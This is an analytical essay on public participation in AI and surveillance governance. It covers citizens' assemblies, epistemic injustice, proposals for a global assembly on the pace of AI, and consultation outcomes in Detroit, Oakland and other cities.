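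Epistemic injustice can begin before anyone speaks. Organisers normally set the agenda and choose the witnesses, and if they belong mostly to dominant groups, they may leave out problems they have never had. In Snohomish, two county councillors suggested AI as the subject. Youngblood said that members "start with a blank page", as HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* reported. But when Jessica Rhodes and other members raised environmental concerns, facilitators steered them back to the topic. These members wrote recommendations on the environment in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators put them in an appendix. Youngblood argued that the assembly had to concentrate on what the county controls and protect everyone's time. This defence has some force, because the assembly had only three weekends.

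The assembly also heard from no county employees, although it was writing rules for them. The county executive kept them away to protect the assembly's independence. Several members objected, and a councillor had recommended sending people from the IT department. The executive's worry was legitimate, but members could have questioned the staff and then deliberated without them. Instead, the members had to guess how the county's systems worked.

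The obvious remedy is to let members change the agenda and call their own witnesses, or to involve the people most affected in planning. Organisers rarely do this. In *Deliberative Mini-Publics* (2021), Nicole Curato and colleagues report that only 13 percent of 120 European examples since 2000 had an open agenda. The appendix in Snohomish shows that members will use this freedom if they have it, but there is little evidence on whether an open agenda produces better or fairer recommendations.

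Adding experts on disadvantaged groups is a weaker remedy than hearing from members of those groups. An assembly on benefit fraud could invite a professor of poverty, who might supply a useful concept. But if she testified instead of claimants, assembly members might infer that claimants can't speak for themselves. Claimants who noticed the "moving penalty" could explain it as witnesses, and a statistician could then say what records would confirm it.

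### Which ways of speaking count as reasons

Theorists of deliberation used to imagine people exchanging calm, general arguments. People practise arguing this way at universities and in professional jobs, and listeners easily mistake fluency for good sense. Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg found that members of marginalised groups more often offer personal testimony, express emotion and tell stories. Others may treat what they say as subjective. For example, "My payment stopped when I moved, and I lost the flat" is evidence about a benefit system, even though it doesn't sound like a policy argument.

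Young's remedy was to accept stories and rhetoric as proper contributions, and most theorists now agree. But accepting stories does not ensure that listeners take them seriously. The audience has to work out what one woman's loss of her flat implies about thousands of other cases, and some listeners will hear only an upset woman. Even true stories can mislead, as those about the Apple Card did. After each story, an assembly could ask how often the problem occurs and who has the figures, which would treat the speaker as a source of knowledge without treating one case as proof. Researchers have not yet established which kinds of storytelling get marginalised speakers a better hearing.

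In Snohomish, members first wrote down what they wanted to say and discussed it with one other person because, as Youngblood said, not everyone is ready to speak in a big group. This is easy to do and probably helps shy people, but it helps less when someone's partner doesn't believe her.

### Who gets the floor

A group's composition also affects who speaks. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Lee Shaker tested this with 94 groups of five people, who had to decide how to share out money (*Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, 2012). Women generally spoke less than men and had less influence. The gap disappeared when women were numerous and the group decided by majority. It also disappeared when women were few but the decision had to be unanimous, because the majority needed their votes and could not ignore them.

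This suggests recruiting more members of the disadvantaged group or changing the voting rule. An 80 percent threshold gives minorities some of the protection of unanimity, though the experiment didn't test one. It also lets six of 29 members block a proposal, and those six could just as easily be the most advantaged members.

Recruiting more people from a small minority is harder. If four of 40 members belong to such a minority and organisers seat everyone at random at five tables of eight, each of the four has a 54 percent chance of being the only one at her table. Seating the four together would prevent this but leave the other four tables with no one from that minority.

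Organisers can instead let a disadvantaged group talk separately first. In *Deliberative Democracy and Inequality* (2009), Karpowitz, Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond studied a panel on municipal broadband whose members came mainly from disempowered groups. The members gained knowledge and confidence, considered a range of views and avoided groupthink. This single case had no comparison group, but it is some evidence against the fear that such panels merely harden opinions.

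Most assemblies rely on facilitators. A passive facilitator only makes sure that members take turns. A more active one asks quiet members to speak, returns to points that others ignored, or supplies a concept that nobody has mentioned. The active style does more to counter hermeneutical injustice, but it also gives one unelected person considerable power over the discussion. Even when a facilitator gets a quiet member to speak, the others may not believe her.

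*Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), by Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues, covers 21 Deliberative Polls and finds no regular tendency for small groups' opinions to move towards those that socially advantaged members held at the start. This is the best evidence that careful design keeps inequality in check. It doesn't show that everyone had an equal hearing, since a group can ignore a claimant's point without moving towards anyone else's view. Participants in these polls also record their opinions in a private questionnaire, which puts them under less pressure than having to agree on a text.

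### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious current proposal would extend citizens' assemblies to the whole world. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that AI development should slow down, but no company or country wants to slow down alone. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang compare this to a "stag hunt". Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter settles for a hare only if he doubts that the others will stay.

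Suppose a lab values a shared slowdown at 10, racing at 6, and slowing down while somebody else races at 0. It should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that every rival will too. If it has five rivals, each 90 percent likely to cooperate independently of the others, the chance that all five cooperate is 59 percent, so the lab races. If each is 95 percent likely to cooperate, the chance is 77 percent, so the lab slows down. Slightly more confidence that rivals will cooperate can therefore change the outcome, even without a world government to compel anyone.

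Landemore thinks assurance requires verification and a witness all sides find credible. Evaluators who are engaged by the labs and apply the labs' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. She proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of labs and governments.

A month earlier, Landemore had set out a wider, three-stage process in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. First, AI chatbots would ask huge numbers of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

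One objection to Landemore's assembly concerns its members' competence. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to setting values and acceptable risks, fixing the limits of emergency powers in advance, and judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It argues that they are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. This seems right, and it means that Landemore's assembly could do only part of its job. Members could decide how much risk of disaster is tolerable. But to tell whether a model had exceeded that level, or whether perplexity is a good measure of progress, they would have to rely on evaluators who depend on the labs for access.

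Another objection is that somebody might capture the process. Random selection makes members hard to bribe or lobby beforehand, since nobody knows who they will be, and *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which favours government by lot, claims that it "shields against capture". But a company could still influence the question, the briefing or the choice of witnesses, and in Landemore's first stage the labs' own products would conduct the interviews and summarise the answers. Landemore acknowledges this danger, citing an investigation which found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of the 88 countries surveyed. She suggests using several models, which would leave a record of where their answers differ, and letting people correct the draft in the later stages. That would help, but a first draft tends to set the agenda for what follows,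 and if time ran out, as she fears it might, the labs' draft would be the only one.

The hardest objection to the global assembly concerns its authority. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that the UN set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in August 2025, and a campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to bring citizens' deliberation into such international talks. Landemore accepts that the result would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments face some consequences for flouting. However, the declaration took decades to acquire that influence, and she argues for acting now because there may be only a few years left.

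Governments would also have to regard the assembly as a fair witness. An assembly of 100 members allocated by population would have about 18 from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. The US government would probably object to those numbers, and might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five American polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration still rejected a slowdown because, in Trump's words, "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this would rather race even if it were certain that everyone else would slow down, so it isn't in a stag hunt and no witness could reassure it into stopping.

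*AI and Democratic Publics*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, criticises this whole line of research for concentrating on random selection and deliberation. It argues for studying lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour instead. The subpostmasters are a good example of what such a public can do, since they campaigned for ten years before the Post Office settled. An assembly, by contrast, breaks up after its final vote. One Snohomish member, Mhindra Lukka, saw the proposed oversight board as a way to continue the assembly's work by taking up problems it had no time to consider.

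## Whether public input changes decisions

Snohomish County can ignore the advice it asked its assembly for, and most people who consult the public about AI keep the same freedom. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (*The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers whose authors had involved users or affected people in designing an AI system, and interviewed 12 of those authors.

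All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, such as how a system explains its outputs. Only eight gave them any influence over the model itself, such as its thresholds, and only eight involved them in deciding what the system was for. No project let them decide against using AI. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that asked for people's preferences or values through surveys, role-playing and similar methods, 57 did so only once. If DWP had developed its advances model this way, claimants might have improved the wording of a letter but would have had no say in how many honest people the model flags.

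Some projects replaced the affected people with stand-ins. Actors played patients, educators played children, and one interviewee used colleagues at a technology company who shared a background with the intended users. Other teams trained a model to vote as participants would. One researcher who did this found that participants' priorities had changed by the end of the exercise, because answering the questions made them think about other people's needs.

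The researchers mostly blamed a lack of time and money. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but thought this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because a token consultation can take the place of a real one.

The way the review selected papers partly explains its most striking result. If participants had persuaded a team not to use AI, the team would have had no AI design to publish. The papers also came from computing conferences, so the review is better evidence about researchers than about governments.

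### What an agency writes down

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) blame record-keeping for how little changes even when public agencies consult people sincerely. An agency can account only for what it has written down, and it usually chooses the categories before anyone speaks. A worry about data security fits a category, but "you shouldn't be doing this at all" often doesn't. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", after the political scientist James Scott's argument that states simplify society to administer it.

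Suppose 100 residents attend a meeting about a city's fraud-detection model. Sixty want the city to scrap it, and 40 want clearer letters. The city's comment form has headings only for data security and clarity. Half of the opponents also mention data security, so the form records 30 comments on data security and 40 on clarity. The city encrypts its files, rewrites its letters and truthfully reports that it acted on every recorded comment. The report doesn't mention that most of the residents wanted no model.

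Pandey and Saxena looked for this pattern in 22 documents about three American cases: Allegheny County's tool for scoring child-welfare hotline reports, facial recognition in Detroit, and surveillance technology in Oakland, California. Most were official documents, such as contracts, policies and evaluations. They also included material from community groups to compare what people had said with what officials recorded. They noted whether residents spoke for themselves or appeared only as a number, what words described their contribution, how the agency justified its decision, where in the document the public appeared, and what was missing. Both researchers coded all the documents and settled disagreements by discussion, but published no figures on how often they had agreed.

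An Allegheny County FAQ says that community engagement "has been a priority" and mentions six meetings. An evaluation shows that the "external stakeholders" were mainly staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents lists families scored by the tool among the participants. A 2019 study of affected people's views, co-written by the tool's two lead designers, recorded objections to treating poverty as a sign of danger. The official documents never list this among the objections the county considered, even though the designers knew of it, which fits the theory well.

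The method's weakness is that documents can't show who else was in the room or what an official changed after a phone call. Pandey and Saxena reply that interviews would reveal only what officials believe they did, while they are studying what happens to people's words in the record. This is a fair defence of their claims about records, but they also claim that the records help explain why decisions don't change, which would require evidence of how officials reached those decisions.

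### Detroit's hearings

Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition software in 2017 without consulting the public or getting the city council's approval. Civil rights groups opposed the contract at several hearings before the council voted on extending it in September 2020. Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the council that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate replied, in effect, that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract.

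Pandey and Saxena argue that Petty was describing how the city treats its Black residents, and that the council reduced this to one preference among others, which could be outweighed. They use the philosopher Kelly Oliver's distinction between giving testimony, which an institution can file under its existing categories, and bearing witness to an injustice that those categories leave out.

Detroit is a weak example of a demand being left out of the record, though. Petty wanted the city to stop using the software, and her side lost the council vote on whether to keep it. Tate may have answered her badly, but a majority can hear an argument and still reject it. The researchers also took the exchange from a local radio station's report, so a journalist, not the council, chose which words to keep.

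The campaign did win some restrictions on police surveillance outside that vote. In 2019, after months of protest, the city's police oversight board had limited facial recognition to still images and to serious crimes such as violent offences and home invasions. In 2021 the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. It makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define and the council can approve in closed session. Petty, who has described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of organising, warned that the police could keep extending the exception.

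A lawsuit achieved more than the hearings did. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to an image of the thief. He sued, and a 2024 settlement bars the police from arresting anyone based only on such a match. Suing let Williams make the police answer him in court, which nobody at the hearings could do.

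### What Oakland's residents won

Oakland's residents fought a plan for a surveillance centre at the city's port, and in 2016 the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers. A later ordinance requires the police to get the city council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. Before approving it, the council must consider the commission's recommendation and decide that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. The ordinance thus requires consultation before the city can act, while Allegheny's FAQ describes consultation the county has already done.

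Pandey and Saxena think Oakland partly escaped the legibility trap, and they credit four conditions:

1. The law established a power to refuse before any particular technology came up.
2. The commission is legally independent of the police.
3. The police have to show that a technology is worth having.
4. The police have to report on its use every year.

They add that residents secured all four by organising outside the city government. They compare this to participatory design in Scandinavia, which began in the 1970s and 1980s with trade unions that could back up workers' demands.

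Even so, in 2021 a group led by the chair of Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission sued, alleging that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents the commission had requested. The volunteer commissioners had no full-time staff to pursue the documents. In September 2025, two of the commission's nine seats were vacant, according to its *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025).

That autumn the police proposed a $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, whose cameras photograph the license plates of passing cars so police can look up where a car has been. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reports that the commission voted 4–2 against the plan in October and that a council committee split 2–2 in November. According to the Stop Flock Coalition's campaign page, *Tell City Council*, people sent over 5,000 letters to the mayor and council. KTVU reported in *Oakland approves contract with Flock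 Safety for license-plate cameras* that the council approved the contract 7–1 in December after four hours of discussion.

The power to refuse belongs to the Oakland City Council, and the city's privacy commission can only advise it. In *Oakland City Council Votes to Continue Contract with Flock*, Flock Safety claimed that the vote "reflects what communities across Oakland have been saying for months", although the privacy commission had rejected the plan.

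The vote doesn't prove that democracy failed, however, because the campaigners may not have represented the wider public. Oakland has more than 400,000 residents, and people who want cameras are less likely to write letters than people who object to them. Seven elected councillors may have judged correctly that most of their voters wanted the contract.

The ordinance has been more reliable as a source of information. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* for June 2026 shows that the police still give the commission annual reports on their drones, DNA equipment and helicopter cameras. *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026) describes the report on Flock, which showed that the cameras had recorded about 638 million number plates in 2025, roughly 1.75 million a day, and that the police had let dozens of other agencies search the data.

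The same writer had confirmed with the police that the city still hadn't signed the contract, eight months after the vote. Nobody seemed to know why. The existing cameras kept running, perhaps under an older agreement with the state highway police, but the extra ones that the police had called necessary never went up, even though supporters of the contract had won the vote.

### Participation with teeth

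Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, would object to most of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, because they think being at the mercy of someone else's will is wrong in itself. The subjects of a benevolent dictator, for example, have no guarantee that he will still treat them kindly tomorrow. Likewise, developers who decide whom to invite, which suggestions count and when to stop listening have arbitrary power over the participants, even if they listen carefully.

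Participation therefore needs legal force, or what Maas and Moreno Inglés call "teeth". Under their proposal, the law would place an independent person or body, trained in including the public, in the design process to advise on whom to involve and check whether the developers took the answers seriously. Developers would have to disclose what people told them and what they did about it, and participants could contest this. The EU's AI Act is much weaker. Its introductory text says that developers should involve outsiders "when relevant" and that organisations using high-risk systems "could" do so.

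They also answer Himmelreich, who thinks AI adds no coercion of its own, by arguing that nobody in a modern society can opt out of AI in medicine, finance and the courts. This uses the word "coercion" too broadly, since nobody can easily opt out of electricity either. But in a case like DWP's, where the state already has power over a claimant's income, the argument for giving public input the power to change decisions doesn't depend on AI being coercive.

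A more serious problem is that officials can comply with a legal duty only on paper. Pandey and Saxena point out that a law requiring consultation also requires proof of consultation, so agencies will favour the kinds of participation that are easy to prove. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* similarly argues that audits collect criticism and turn it into harmless reports. San Francisco announced new safeguards for Flock data in autumn 2026, but Sturm (2026), in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’*, reports that similar laws had already failed to prevent questionable searches. Officials can even use a law as an excuse. The city's police keep Flock photos longer than forces in other Bay Area cities, and they say a 2023 ordinance leaves them no choice, according to Solinsky Duryea (2026), in *Mayor’s ‘strong’ policies leave police with Flock photos longer*.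 The city's supervisors could amend that ordinance.

This reply is a strong objection to duties to consult but a weaker one to a power to refuse. Police who merely owe the council a report can send a thin one and carry on, but if their permission to use the cameras expires unless the council renews it, they could lose the cameras by sending a thin report. Pandey and Saxena recommend a similar arrangement, along with a duty to publish any demand not to deploy a system. That duty would give the form the heading it lacks for such demands, and officials could no longer claim that nobody had asked them to stop.

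### The work of being consulted

A consultation that changes nothing places little burden on the agency but can place a heavy one on the participants. Berenstain (2016) uses the term "epistemic exploitation" for cases in which privileged people compel marginalised people to educate them about the oppression they face. The work is unpaid and often painful, and it takes time from other things. People who refuse may look hostile or unreasonable.

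Disbelief creates more work. In one of Berenstain's examples, a male graduate student demands that a female student explain why their department was sexist to give all the fellowships to men. She tells him that professors on the committee have harassed her and other women. He answers that she misinterpreted what happened, so she must either defend her experience or appear to have lost the argument.

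Berenstain's account of epistemic exploitation excludes people who freely choose to explain, so it doesn't cover someone who volunteers for a privacy commission because she enjoys the work, even if nobody pays her. A claimant whom DWP invites to a panel may not be choosing as freely. Wielinga and Buijsman note that people may not feel free to turn down an institution that decides important parts of their lives. They may also fear that if they stay away, nobody will mention a problem that hurts others.

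Repeated consultation makes this worse. Suppose DWP holds a panel every time it buys a new system. Claimants explain that payments stall when people move house, the officials change jobs, and their successors ask the next panel the same question. By the third panel, claimants are doing DWP's research, again for nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman cite Pohlhaus, who compares such expectations to asking wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps.

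Pandey and Saxena suggest that speaking repeatedly without getting a real answer also damages people's sense that they can act politically at all. This is plausible, but their main evidence is Petty's remark about exhaustion, and campaigners who win also get exhausted.

Officials face a dilemma if asking people exploits them and not asking excludes them. Neal (2018), in *Epistemic Entrapment*, accepts that Berenstain identifies ways of asking that people should avoid, but objects that Berenstain's account creates more barriers. Officials can avoid much of the dilemma by first reading the records they already have. DWP, for example, has complaints, appeal decisions and notes from earlier panels. It could read those, then ask claimants only what it still doesn't know.

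Paying participants only partly solves the problem of unpaid participation. A fee normally counts as earnings under Universal Credit, and a claimant with no work allowance loses 55p of benefit for every pound she earns. She would keep £45 of a £100 fee. Some claimants are too ill to take part even for money, so Wielinga and Buijsman think officials need other ways to represent them. A fee also doesn't make an agency listen, and one that pays participants well but ignores them gains only the appearance of consent.

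Sharing authority makes participation less futile, because participants can block or change something, but it also gives them more work. Oakland's commissioners, who had no staff, had to read technical policies and press for documents from a police department that had lawyers. Authority without funding may therefore suit retired engineers better than single parents. Wielinga and Buijsman also want someone to record participants' views, so that others can check whether those views had any effect. Pandey and Saxena's study suggests that participants should write that record themselves.

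### Where opposition worked

Several Californian cities dropped Flock in 2025 and 2026. Richmond and Santa Cruz shut down their cameras after privacy breaches, Piedmont Exedra reports. Mountain View voted to end its contract, according to a photo caption in *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (Gokhale, 2025). In October 2026, a San Diego councilmember came out against that city's contract, giving the contract's opponents a council majority (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*). San Francisco's contract is up for renewal in February 2027, according to KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026).

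Opponents in these cities had a definite target: their city's contract with one company. Tech Policy Press' *Participatory AI* argues that participation needs a definite target, such as a particular deployment that public input could change. Elected councillors had the power to end the contract, and they needed voters' support. The cameras also photograph almost everyone who drives, including the sort of people councillors tend to listen to. The A-level protests had similar advantages and succeeded within days.

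The breaches probably also mattered. A councillor who rejects the argument that a city shouldn't track its residents may still cancel a contract because data went to the wrong people. If so, a "data security" objection helped opponents get the cameras removed, and a vendor with better security might have kept the contracts. This is consistent with Pandey and Saxena's theory.

These advantages don't guarantee success. Oakland's campaigners had nearly all of them, and the support of an official commission, but lost 7–1. The successes are also the cases that made the news, while thousands of American communities have kept their cameras. And a breach embarrasses a council even if nobody protests, so some of these cities might have cancelled anyway.

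A favourable decision can also fail to take effect. In August 2026, El Cerrito's Flock surveillance cameras were still up after the deadline for removing them. *El Cerrito residents demand removal of Flock surveillance cameras past deadline* (Bailey, 2026) reports that residents blamed Flock for the delay. Denver's council unanimously rejected a longer contract with Flock in May 2025, but the mayor extended the arrangement that October without a council vote.

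People on benefits have few of the drivers' advantages. They are a minority, many voters distrust them, and they can't easily find out when a model has misused their data. The closest comparison to DWP's model is one that Amsterdam tested in 2023 to select welfare applications for investigation. Journalists from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025 that the city had consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, who opposed the model, and went ahead with the test anyway. The test showed that the model was biased and did no better than the city's caseworkers, so the city abandoned it. If the model had passed, the city would probably have kept it despite the council's objections.
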